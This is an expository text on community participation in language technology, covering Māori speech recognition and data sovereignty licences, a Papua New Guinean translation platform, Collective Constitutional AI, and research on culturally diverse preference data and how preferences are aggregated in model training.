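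Another reply is that many small groups can work at once. Masakhane's members covered over 30 languages in about a year without waiting for one central team to reach each one. Aya, a later project, had volunteers write training examples in dozens of languages. Training and publications can also be worth more to a student than a small fee. But Masakhane's early members were mostly undergraduates, and a farmer with no reliable internet connection would get much less from weekly video calls.

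Local groups may not need enormous computing power either. *The African Languages Lab* (2026) reports that a model with one billion parameters, trained on its data, matched or beat Google Translate in several languages, including Yoruba and Twi. This suggests that a team with modest resources can compete once it has the data.

None of these replies fully answers the objection about scale. Africa has over 2,000 languages, and LINGUA Africa's 26 projects cover just over 50 languages, dialects and signed languages. Five of the projects include Swahili. Speaker-led research can cover a language in more depth than a global model does, but at this rate it would not reach most languages for decades. For those languages, a rough model from a large company may be the only one available for some time.

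The money also creates a new dependence on funders. The Gates Foundation and Meta paid for Swivuriso, and the backers of LINGUA Africa helped choose its winners. Even when speakers do the research, a foundation or company can decide which research happens. Paid speakers also may not share in later profits, because Swivuriso's open licence lets any company build a commercial product from the recordings without paying them again.

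## The case for community ownership and control

Researchers often release data under open licences like Swivuriso's so that others can check and reuse it. Critics object that speakers who help plan and record a dataset may lose any say over it once it is public, which reduces their role to supplying raw material. They propose data sovereignty, a community's right to decide how data about it or from it is collected, used and shared.

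### Bird's argument against saving languages with data

Steven Bird built tools for recording endangered languages, including a phone app, before living and working in an Aboriginal community in northern Australia. *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology* (Bird, 2020) rejects the assumption behind that earlier work that recordings lead to teaching materials and software, which then keep a language alive. After 25 years, there was little evidence that documentation had done much to save languages, and technologists had not systematically tested whether their tools helped.

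Languages usually decline because parents stop passing them on, often after governments have punished children for speaking them. Collecting more data does not undo that, and Bird argues that it can repeat the original harm, because outsiders again decide what the language is for. In one case, a speech scientist asked a linguist for recordings and translations but did not want the transcriptions, the dictionary or any contact with speakers, because working from almost no material was a more interesting technical problem.

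Bird wants outsiders to support plans that a community has already made. Researchers would judge a project by how much of the money reached Indigenous people, what the community received, and whether local people could keep it running.

The evidence that technology harms languages is weaker than the evidence against the claim that it saves them. Bird relies on fieldwork and other scholars' accounts, and does not compare communities with and without such projects. But the argument for self-determination does not depend on that comparison, because people can have a right to control their recordings even if sharing them would do no harm. Bird also regretted not finding a way to write the paper with an Indigenous colleague. *Centering the Speech Community* (Bird and Yibarbuk, 2024) later described the pair's five years of working together in West Arnhem, where Yibarbuk lives.

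### Local languages and trade languages

Bird (2022), in *Local Languages, Third Spaces, and other High-Resource Scenarios*, also questions whether every language needs the same technology. The label "low-resource" covers both Tamil, with 75 million speakers and an ancient literature, and Cree, with 75,000 speakers and few written texts. Bird instead sorts languages by what people use them for:

| Kind of language | Typical use | Technology Bird recommends |
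|---|---|---|
| Standardised, such as English or Irish | Writing, schooling and mass media | Translation and speech recognition |
| Contact or trade language, such as a creole or Aboriginal English | Dealing with people from elsewhere | Better support for local varieties |
| Local, usually small and mostly spoken | Life and knowledge in a particular place | Tools that speakers help to conceive |

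Suppose officials need to send a tsunami warning. Software can translate it from French into English, and speakers of Aboriginal English can then restate it for people who know the local languages. These people adapt the warning as they pass it on. Adaptation matters because an accurate translation of "run to higher ground" could send villagers on the Indonesian island of Flores into the path of a landslide.

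This plan would help many people with far fewer systems than building translation software for every language would require. But it depends on a bilingual person being present and willing to help, and a patient may not want a neighbour to interpret a diagnosis. If some speakers of local languages want translation software, Bird's principle of self-determination should take priority over the plan.

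### How much say participants get

In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) reviewed 80 papers on participatory AI projects and interviewed 12 of their authors. Most of the projects consulted people without letting them make important decisions.

| What participants could do | Projects, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Help shape the user interface | 80 |
| Help set the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
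| Give input on the model, such as its features or objectives | 8 |
| Take part throughout the project | 3 |
| Rule out using AI | 0 |

Project leaders chose the participants in 74 cases. Of the 68 projects that asked for preferences or values, 57 did so only once. One interviewee said, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but thought this was better than nothing. Other interviewees blamed deadlines, funding and company targets.

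The zero in the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because a project whose participants rejected AI at the start would probably not have produced a paper on designing an AI system. The review also covered fields such as healthcare and robotics, so it doesn't show how often language projects share power. Its results do resemble those for sign-language translation, where signers had no say in decisions.

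Mona Sloane and colleagues distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Recording speech for a company is work, and calling it empowerment can obscure whether and how much the speakers are paid. Abeba Birhane and colleagues separate projects that use participation to improve an algorithm from those that use it to improve the design process or explore ideas together. They note that there is no agreed minimum standard for judging participation.

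Harini Suresh and colleagues argued in 2024 that general-purpose models make sharing power even harder. Nurses and patients can say what a clinic's translation tool should do, but they have few concrete choices to discuss when a model is meant for every purpose. A handful of companies also control the models that thousands of applications depend on. Suresh and colleagues proposed an intermediate layer in which people from a particular field develop shared data, rules and oversight. A language community could plausibly run such a layer, with its own tests and adapted models, but a company would still control the underlying model.

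*Local AI Research Groups are Preserving Non-English Languages in the Digital Age* (Radiya-Dixit, 2024) cites a survey in which only 33% of researchers working on languages with moderate or low resources consistently received credit for helping to create datasets or models. The figure doesn't cover ordinary speakers, who may be less likely to appear as authors. Masakhane responded by accepting contributions of data and lived experience as grounds for authorship.

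### The CARE principles

In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles for Indigenous data, which concern who benefits from the data and who makes decisions about it. They complement the FAIR principles, which researchers follow to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable.

| Principle | What it asks | Example in a speech project |
|---|---|---|
| Collective benefit | Data should benefit the community | The recordings lead to a tool that speakers want |
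| Authority to control | Indigenous people govern their data | The community can refuse a company's request |
| Responsibility | Data users build respectful relationships and local skills | Researchers train speakers to maintain the model |
| Ethics | Data users limit harm, including from future uses | The agreement covers voice cloning |

The CARE principles are not law, and they can conflict. For example, a council might use its authority to refuse a tool that would benefit most speakers. Under CARE, the community should have authority, but a project still needs a way to decide who exercises it.

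### Te Hiku Media's speech recogniser

Te Hiku Media is a charity that belongs collectively to five tribes in the far north of New Zealand, according to RNZ, the country's public broadcaster. It began as a radio station in 1990 and built a large archive of Māori speech. Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* explains that transcribing the archive by hand was slow and expensive, so the station decided to automate the work.

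That required recordings with matching text. Te Hiku first explained the project to elders and asked them to read phrases aloud, then opened it to children and adult learners. More than 2,500 people signed up in ten days, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. Mahelona and Jones (2020), in *Indigenous ASR*, report that the campaign produced over 300 hours of labelled speech, enough to build Te Hiku's first recogniser.

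Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024) report in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* that Te Hiku's training data then grew from about 400 to 5,000 hours, and the share of words the system got wrong fell from 27% to 10%. Te Hiku also changed the model's design, so the extra speech may not account for the whole improvement. The team measured both error rates on its own Māori test set and did not compare the system with one built by outsiders.

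One update shows how control affected the software. The recogniser dropped text when a second person started speaking. Te Hiku's language specialists prepared an hour of radio news to test this, and the engineers trained the recogniser on joined clips of different speakers. The next version made fewer errors overall but no longer handled a northern pronunciation.

Speakers in the region often pronounce the written *wh* as *h*. The model had previously turned the spoken *hakarongo* into the standard spelling *whakarongo*, "to listen", but now it sometimes wrote *whakamua*, "forward", as *haka mua*, which makes no sense, so the specialists held back the release. They were willing to tolerate confusion between the tense markers *ko* and *kua*, because either could be grammatical in the sentence.

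Te Hiku's team suspected that 930 hours of added English had taught the model to write an *h* whenever a speaker pronounced one. The team then added about 90 hours of regionally varied Māori and over 500 hours of synthetic speech that switched between languages. This fixed the problem, and the overall error rate fell further. Te Hiku was using the same kind of synthetic data as large companies, but people responsible to the tribes decided whether the result was good enough.

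The usual error rate would not have revealed the problem, because it counts every wrong word equally. Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* that choices about errors, spellings and supported dialects amount to language policy. They want affected communities to help make those choices and audit the results.

This independence was expensive. Mahelona (2022), in *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, lists $15 million in funding among Te Hiku's achievements, and a government science fund is supporting its language project for seven years. Smaller tools can cost less. *Maori text to speech model spurns big tech's values* (2026) reports that Keegan and Eng made an effective synthetic Māori voice from less than eight hours of good recordings. They used open-source software that can run offline, so a community could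 use such a voice without sending data to a company.

### What a licence can control

Te Hiku releases its tools under a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, explains that anyone who wants to connect software to Te Hiku's language tools must sign a binding agreement. The agreement forbids surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data and building collections of Māori text or speech. It also forbids any use inconsistent with the principles of Māori data sovereignty, though people could disagree about which uses those are.

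Papa Reo, Te Hiku's language-technology project, argues in its licence that access should be limited because many Indigenous people lack the resources to take advantage of public tools and data. A company with engineers and computing power can turn an open dataset into a product much faster than a small radio station can. Te Hiku has itself benefited from openness, since it built its first speech recogniser on Mozilla's open-source software. The argument for treating Te Hiku's use of open resources differently from a large technology company's is that the two do not start with equal power.

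An agreement binds only those who sign it. Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that 1,381 of those hours were in Māori. *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023) objects, asking who gave developers access to Indigenous data and the right to release something derived from it (quoted in Willison, 2023).

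It is hard to withdraw a language after training. In *Māori language governance & removal*, a post on a model-sharing site, mmitchell proposed that OpenAI work with Māori to clarify permitted uses, then retrain Whisper without the language. Someone pointed out in reply that the request was on the page for an English-only version. Removing Māori from the versions that include it would still have meant retraining and replacing models that people could already download.

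Communities have more control over recordings before they put them online. Mahelona advises them not to store data on "free" platforms such as YouTube. *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty* (Mathieson, 2026) reports that a Māori organisation is building its own storage network. For material that circulates, Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab* describes how a New Zealand government lab uses Te Hiku's licence by default and embeds its conditions in each image, report or video.

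Other licences allow wider use but are meant to share the benefits. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, developed at the University of Pretoria, gives users in developing countries easier terms than users in richer ones, who must agree to share benefits. In 2025, South African researchers published the Esethu licence with a set of isiXhosa recordings, also to return benefits to the community. Such licences could address the complaint that companies profit from Swivuriso without paying speakers again, if someone can afford to enforce them.

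The Mozilla Data Collective platform lets contributors govern how others license and use their datasets. This is a change from Mozilla's Common Voice project, which asked volunteers to donate recordings to the public domain. The Collective has also added a way for communities to charge for their data, according to *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI* (Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues, 2026). Payment gives a community some bargaining power, but whoever uploads a dataset still has to divide the money fairly among its contributors.

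### Vavanagi, a platform for 10,000 speakers

Te Hiku had a broadcasting archive and substantial public funding, while the Hula speakers of Papua New Guinea started with a WhatsApp group. Members were discussing slow progress on Bible translation and wondered whether AI could help. One of them, who had a technical background but was not a web developer, built the Vavanagi platform with AI coding assistants. By the time the paper *Vavanagi* appeared in 2026, the technology had cost less than $20 in total.

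An administrator loads English sentences, translators write or record them in Hula, and reviewers check the language and cultural fit. Reviewers can return a translation with comments instead of rejecting it. Seventy-seven translators and four reviewers had produced 12,124 sentence pairs by 2026, and reviewers had approved 91% of sentences after a single translation. The translators finished the first 2,000 sentences in two weeks and another 1,500 in three days.

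Hula people in the cities, who often have more money but use the language less, pay into a prize fund for translators in the village. The rate is 0.10 kina per sentence, so the whole collection would cost about 1,200 kina, or a few hundred US dollars. That is very little for skilled translation, but the money comes from other members of the community, and the community owns the collection.

The paper places Vavanagi at the top of its own scale of community involvement. But the data is stored in Firebase, a Google cloud service, so the community controls access to the data without owning the servers. The source sentences are in English, which also limits which Hula concepts the collection is likely to capture.

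Vavanagi shows that a small community can organise data collection cheaply. The team had not yet trained a translation model, but it hopes to build a spoken Hula–English translator for use at markets. Following Bird's model would probably mean starting with the contact language, Tok Pisin, which is putting pressure on Hula, but these speakers have chosen to develop Hula itself.

### Why a community may refuse coverage

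Some knowledge is meant only for certain people. Te Hiku's specialists can keep restricted material out of a training set and share it only with people entitled to hear it. Many Māori consider information about ancestry sacred. Kukutai describes an app that lets families record it in encrypted form on their own devices or on a computer their kinship group controls, and the company that makes the app keeps no copy. A language model trained on the same records could repeat them to anyone.

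Speech recognition also makes conversations searchable. This helps someone looking for a grandparent's story in an archive, but it could equally help the police or an employer monitor what people say. Speakers of a language that machines cannot transcribe have some protection from such monitoring, even if they never planned it.

Speakers may also dislike a permanent record of their mistakes. Technologists want exact transcripts of natural speech, including hesitations, but Bird notes that speakers often prefer to make polished examples. A community might therefore publish edited stories but keep the raw recordings private, or allow a dictionary but refuse a synthetic voice. Coverage would then be a poor measure of success, because some of the gaps would be deliberate.

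### What refusal costs other speakers

Meta's speech team warned about leaving languages without tools, and that risk remains when a community itself chooses to restrict its recordings. If the best recordings are under a restrictive licence, mainstream products may ignore the language or learn it from worse material. Whisper shows that a licence on one archive does not necessarily keep the language out of large models, so the licence may exclude only the data that speakers have checked most carefully.

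Te Hiku partly answers this objection by building its own tools and letting approved outsiders use them. A company could also negotiate for access and have speakers check its results before release. But the ban on using Te Hiku's tools to build Māori collections could hold back independent researchers as well as large companies, and few languages have an organisation able to provide alternative tools. No study has measured whether the benefits of control outweigh the loss of access for speakers.

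It is also unclear who gets to refuse on a community's behalf. Bird warns that no community speaks with one voice and that outsiders can end up serving particular clans or gatekeepers. Vavanagi's four reviewers are the administrators of the WhatsApp language group, so they are easy to find but not necessarily representative. The local institutions that hold the rights to LiveLanguage's lexicons may not be representative either. Taiuru, a Māori writer on data rights, objects even to the phrase "Māori data sovereignty" on its own, because authority traditionally lies with particular tribes and kinship groups.

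Te Hiku has a better claim to authority than most technology projects because it belongs to five northern tribes, sought the elders' support and prioritises Indigenous staff. However, it recorded people from across the country, and its duty to those tribes does not automatically give it authority over every other dialect.

Individual ownership would not remove the difficulty. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* reports that Te Hiku's contributors keep ownership of their data, but it quotes the view that information about a family or tribe is inherently collective. A woman might want to give a company her recording of a family story that her cousins want to keep private. Individual ownership would let her share it over their objections, while a tribal body with the final say could overrule her. Neither Leoni and colleagues nor *Vavanagi* describes a formal way for speakers to appeal such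 a decision.

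## The case for public input into a model's values and preferences

A community that owns its recordings can decide who uses them, but this gives it no influence over how a general chatbot advises people about marriage or debt. Developers shape much of that advice when they train the model on preferences. Supporters of public input argue that a language's speakers need a say in this training too, because a model can write their language fluently and still answer with another society's judgements.

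*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence for this from India. It compared six models built for Indian languages with six global ones, using surveys of values and questions about customs. The Indian models matched Indian norms no better than the global models did, and an average American respondent's answers were closer to Indian values than those of any Indian model. In a separate test, 115 Indians wrote about subjects such as a favourite festival or food with AI suggestions. Both kinds of model pushed the writing towards Western or exoticised descriptions.

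Agarwal and colleagues mainly blame a shortage of culturally grounded text, especially for pretraining, and call for more writing by Indian communities. If they are right, public input into preferences comes too late to fix the whole problem. Ziems and colleagues likewise want developers to address human values at every stage.

### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, trains them partly with a method called Constitutional AI. A model compares two answers against a written principle, and developers use its choices as training data in place of some human ratings. The list of principles is the constitution. Anthropic wrote the original one, drawing on sources such as the UN's declaration of human rights. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked members of the public to produce another. The project was a collaboration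 between Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, and had six steps:

1. **Choosing a population.** The team recruited 1,002 adults in the United States, representative by age, gender, income and region. It could not balance the sample by race, because the recruiting firm's tools did not track it. It also screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI.
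2. **Gathering principles and votes.** Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The team supplied 21 examples to start with. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
3. **Moderating.** The team removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and requests that a constitution could not fulfil, such as reporting crimes. This left 275 statements.
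4. **Writing the constitution.** The team kept the statements with the broadest support, merged similar ones and turned them into instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
5. **Training.** The team trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same.
6. **Comparing.** Both models took the same tests.

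To find broad support, Polis first grouped participants who voted alike, which produced two groups. The team then scored each statement:

group-aware consensus = share of group 1 that agrees × share of group 2 that agrees

A statement with 95% support in one group and 50% in the other scores only 0.48. To enter the constitution, a statement needed a score of at least 0.723, which takes about 85% support in each group. The team chose this cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's, but a shorter or longer constitution would have been just as defensible.

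About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's constitution put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. The model trained on it gave fewer stereotyped answers than the other model on all nine social dimensions of a standard bias test, and the reduction was comparatively large for disability. It was about as capable as the other model, scoring 72.3% against 72.4% on a test of general knowledge and 85.6% against 85.2% on school mathematics.

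Human raters found the two models about equally helpful. Raters also compared the models on harmlessness, and the scores differed by 22 points, enough for one model to win about 53% of the time. The paper calls this score "harmlessness" in the text but "harmfulness" in the table, so it isn't clear which model did better.

The comparison isolates the effect of the constitution's content, and a developer who happened to write the same principles would have got the same model. Public input mattered because it produced principles that Anthropic had not included. The team trained only one model on each constitution, so it could not tell how much the bias scores would vary between training runs. It also had no direct measure of how well either model followed its principles.

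Public input may not make a model's opinions more like the public's. The model trained on the public's constitution matched Americans' political opinions slightly less well, by two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined more often to give an opinion. The participants had asked for an impartial assistant, which doesn't require it to share their views.

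All the participants lived in the United States, so the results cannot show what people elsewhere would choose. Participants mostly agreed with one another, but a group from several countries might not. Even within the United States, the sample provides little information about speakers of small languages. Navajo, for example, has roughly 170,000 speakers, so a representative sample of this size would include fewer than one on average. For communities with little experience of AI, Huang and colleagues recommend providing more education and more time for deliberation, and adapting the language and format to local norms.

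Participants also had limited power. They wrote and voted on principles, but researchers chose the cut-off and wording, and conflicts between principles were left to the model. Participants did not discuss the statements with one another or see examples of how a model might apply them. People who all want a "respectful" chatbot could still disagree about whether it should contradict a grandparent.

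### Why annotators often see four versions of the same answer

Preference data can avoid some of this vagueness, because annotators choose between actual answers. But they can only choose from the answers they are shown. After a bereavement, one person may want a chatbot's reply to draw on their faith, and another may want a secular reply. If all the candidate answers are secular, the first person can't express that preference by choosing among them.

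*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants read everyday requests and chose between answers selected to differ on two scales from research on values. One scale runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy. Most people's choices averaged out near the middle of the scales, but every country had many people who leaned toward each of the four combinations, such as traditional values with self-expression.

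The team then gave the same requests to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the answers were secular and self-expressive, and their range covered only 41% of people's preference scores. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted towards traditional and survival values.

Developers usually get candidate answers by running a model several times on the same request. Each run is independent, so the most likely kind of answer keeps coming up. If a model has a 4% chance of giving a traditional answer, for example, the chance of at least one in a set of four is:

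1 − 0.96⁴ = 0.15

Zhang and colleagues found that, on average, 15% of sets contained a traditional answer and 30% contained one based on survival values. Developers can raise a setting called temperature to make a model's choice of words more random, but this did not reliably produce a wider range of values, since a model can phrase the same secular advice in four ways.

The remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes similar answers less likely. To do this, the team asked a single model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival answer to 53%.

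To test whether this affected what a model could learn, Zhang and colleagues trained models towards each end of the two scales. Models trained on ordinary candidates beat the originals only about as often as expected by chance, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. Models trained on negatively correlated candidates from a single model beat the originals about 70% to 90% of the time.

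GPT-4o rather than people picked the preferred answers and judged the results, so this experiment shows that wider candidate sets let a model learn values it would otherwise miss, but not that users were happier with the outcome. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have already learned about these values but don't express them by default. That is more encouraging for public input than *Fluent but Foreign*, which attributes the problem to missing text. Both could be right. A model may have learned plenty about traditional values in Italy but almost nothing about what Hula speakers expect from a polite reply, and asking it for "diverse values" can't bring out values absent from its training data.

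### Community Alignment and PRISM

Meta used the new sampling method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of preferences from the same five countries, in English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. The main earlier dataset, PRISM, dates from 2024 and contains people's ratings of conversations with 21 models. Many of these conversations were about values or controversial subjects. PRISM's participants lived in far more countries, but the conversations were almost entirely in English, and over 40% of participants were in the United States or Britain.

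| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between answers | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries | 75 | 5 |
| Annotators in samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | 473, in two countries | 2,215, in all five countries |
| Median comparisons per annotator | 19 | 67 |

In Community Alignment, at least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 requests, so researchers can see where annotators disagree about the same answers. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices. One praised an answer for recognising that each child develops at their own pace, and a developer can learn more from that explanation than from a vote alone. Annotators wrote many of the requests themselves. Meta paid them $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their education and country.

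None of the five languages is low-resource, so the dataset does not show whether the method works for low-resource languages. If models write poorly in a language, its speakers might choose the response with the fewest language errors instead of the one with the best advice.

### Training on people's preferences

Researchers have begun to train on both datasets. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) used PRISM to build a separate reward model for each of seven countries, including Chile, South Africa and Mexico. A reward model learns from preference data to predict which answer people will favour, and developers use its scores to train a chatbot.

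A general reward model predicted the seven countries' choices correctly 58.6% of the time on average. Further training on each country's own data raised this to 62.1%. The team's method, which concentrates on choices the general model got wrong but gives less weight to the most extreme disagreements, reached 63.4%. Most of the gain therefore came from using local data. Training only on the disagreements, without the weighting, cut accuracy to 46.9%, which is worse than guessing, because people in Chile and elsewhere share many preferences that a model trained only on their differences doesn't learn.

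Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, tried to reach more countries without recruiting annotators. They took the answers of 100 people from each of 20 countries in a large international values survey and used language models to turn these into about 500,000 pairs of preferred and rejected chatbot replies. They then trained models for five of the countries and compared the models' answers to workplace and social dilemmas with published scores for each country's culture. The average error fell by 16% for Japan and 28% for India.

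Training on Community Alignment, by comparison, helped moderately in India and not in Brazil. Indian evaluators found the PLURAL model's answers more typical of their country's values than the Community Alignment model's 62% of the time. Brazilian evaluators did so 52% of the time, no better than chance. However, Community Alignment records what people want from an assistant, while the evaluators judged what is typical of their country, and the American participants in Collective Constitutional AI showed that these can differ.

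The trained models kept only about 18% of the variation between the countries' cultural scores, so they differed from one another much less than the countries do. The project also reproduced survey answers that many people would reject, such as the view that men have more right to a job than women. It leaves others to decide what a model should do with such views.

PLURAL represents people through answers they gave a survey interviewer, perhaps years earlier. They had no part in deciding that a chatbot should repeat those answers. Relying on an existing survey makes the approach cheap and easy to extend to all 92 countries the survey covers, but the approach ranks below consultation on Arnstein's ladder.

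### Whether surveys of a model's values are reliable

Much of the evidence that models favour Western values comes from giving them questionnaires written for people. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested five leading models of the time on questions from international opinion surveys and found that the answers depended heavily on how the questions were presented. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries' answers.

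Some apparent values came entirely from the question format. Earlier research had suggested that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they forced the model to choose between countries, but when they added a neutral option, the model chose it every time.

The measured distance between a model's answers and a population's also depends on how researchers generate the answers. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compares a small Mistral model's answers with those of Americans. When the model explained its reasoning and the answers came from repeated random runs, the distance was 0.022, about the distance between two Western countries. It was 0.188, well over twice the distance between Germany and Iran, when the model always chose its most likely next word.

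Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put a number on the problem by testing 12 models on ten questions:

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation across repeated runs + variation across prompt wordings) ÷ variation between models

The ratio was above 1, meaning that the noise was larger than the differences between models, for 49 of the 117 model-question pairs that could be scored (42%). Changing only the tone of the prompt could move a model as far on a map of world values as the distance between two countries. Yet all ten models that could be placed on the map, including those built in China, landed in its self-expressive half.

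These findings are compatible because the ratio measures whether researchers can tell models apart. If every model leans the same way, the differences between them are small and the ratio is high, even if the shared lean is real. So surveys can support the broad claim that models lean towards self-expression, but not the claim that one model is closer to Brazil and another to Japan. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of political questionnaires, similarly found that rewording the questions left the overall pattern of answers much the same, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94, but shifted four models' positions on economic policy in English.

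Stability also varies between models. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked eight models about the same votes in German, French, Italian and Romansh, a small language of Switzerland. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages 97.9% of the time, while a Mistral model did so only half the time and refused to answer 42% of the questions in Romansh. Consistency isn't necessarily better, since a model that gives everyone the same answer may not account for real differences between its users. The shifts also don't follow an obvious cultural pattern. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that a model's political neutral point moves with the language of the prompt, but no language leans the same way on every topic.

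The case for public input is therefore stronger when it relies on what models do in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues still found a lean in replies to everyday requests, as did *Fluent but Foreign*, which included a writing task.

### Combining preferences that conflict

When people's preferences conflict, someone has to decide what to do. The usual method trains one reward model on everyone's choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this method implicitly applies a voting rule that favours whoever the developer hired.

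Suppose 100 speakers compare three answers to a question about whether a widowed mother should move in with her children. Answer A says she should. Answer B advises the family to ask her first, and answer C is a clumsier version of B. Sixty speakers rank them A, B, C, and forty rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer wins.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
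|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Majority rule picks A, which beats each of the others. The Borda count, which ranks answers by their average rank, picks B, although 60 of the 100 speakers prefer A to B. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) cites a proof that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual form of preference training, is equivalent to the Borda count. The equivalence depends on how developers collect the data. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that training follows the majority if only one person judges each comparison.

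In this example averaging helps the minority, because the forty get their first choice and the sixty get their second. But without C on the list, A wins under both rules. Candidate answers that are nearly identical can therefore change the winner as well as hide what people want. If the choice is between a standard greeting and one from a dialect that a tenth of users speak, both rules give everyone the standard greeting. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls this kind of loss "minority erasure".

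Group-aware consensus, the rule in Collective Constitutional AI, gives each opinion group something close to a veto. A small group can block a principle it dislikes, but it can't get one adopted unless the larger group also wants it. The rule also becomes stricter as the number of groups grows. With five groups instead of two, a statement would need about 94% support in each to reach the same score, so a worldwide version might keep only principles as bland as "be helpful". A language minority whose members vote like their neighbours on most subjects would not be counted as a separate group, so it would have no veto over the few statements that matter to it.

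Other rules protect minorities more directly. A developer can maximise the satisfaction of the worst-served group, though a very small group could then determine the answer for everyone. The model can also give each answer in proportion to the number of people who favour it, but a user from the minority will still usually get the majority's answer.

With separate models for different groups, no single set of preferences has to win. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) found in a controlled experiment that learning separate rewards for different kinds of preference narrowed the gap in how well a model served each group. But someone has to draw the boundaries between groups, and each group needs enough data. A model for India could leave out the preferences of Tamil speakers, just as a global model leaves out those of Indians. Oh and colleagues' weighting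 carries a related risk. It treats a country's strongest disagreements with the general model as possible errors, but some of them may be its people's firmest convictions.

A model that is accurate on average can also fail badly for particular groups. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives the example of two equally large groups, one in which 80% favour an answer and one in which 20% do. A model that swaps the two figures still matches the overall figure of 50% but gets both groups wrong. Developers can catch this only by checking each group separately, which is hard when a group has few annotators.

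A model could describe the range of views that people hold, or ask which perspective the user wants, instead of choosing one view itself. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) goes further and argues that models should learn what each user prefers. This would suit someone who doesn't share their community's usual views. But a chatbot that a school or clinic provides for everyone still needs common rules, and personalisation leaves the developer to choose them.

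No method of combining preferences can make up for leaving people out of the data. The Community Alignment dataset, for example, has no comparisons in Bhojpuri, and reweighting the Hindi ones would not show how Bhojpuri speakers want a model to answer them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) argues that problems often start before preferences are combined, when developers choose annotators and write their instructions.

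## Does participation bring in languages and concepts that other methods miss?

Supporters of the engineering approach and supporters of participation disagree about what participation adds to coverage and whether it yields better data and better models. Engineers have covered far more languages. Meta's newest speech and translation systems each handle about 1,600, while Masakhane's members covered over 30 in about a year. But a system can handle a language and still miss a dialect, a local dish or a common prejudice. Several research teams have asked speakers about these, and some compared the answers with what researchers already had.

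### Open questions about stereotypes in India

Developers test models for prejudice using lists of stereotypes, each of which pairs a group with a trait. The test misses any prejudice that isn't on the list. By 2023 researchers had built two such lists that covered India. For one, they combined lists of groups and traits, and annotators marked which pairs were real stereotypes. For the other, a language model generated stereotypes and people from different regions checked them. Annotators in both projects could reject a stereotype but not add one.

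Dev, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Building Socio-culturally Inclusive Stereotype Resources with Community Engagement*, asked people to write down stereotypes themselves. They surveyed 800 students at public universities in the north, south, east and west of India, half of them in cities and half in suburban areas. Each student read a definition and a few examples, then wrote down between 5 and 15 stereotypes. The work took about half an hour and paid 1,000 rupees. The 655 usable responses produced SPICE, a dataset of over 2,000 stereotypes. It covers about 500 identity terms missing from the two earlier datasets, which covered only 27 between them.

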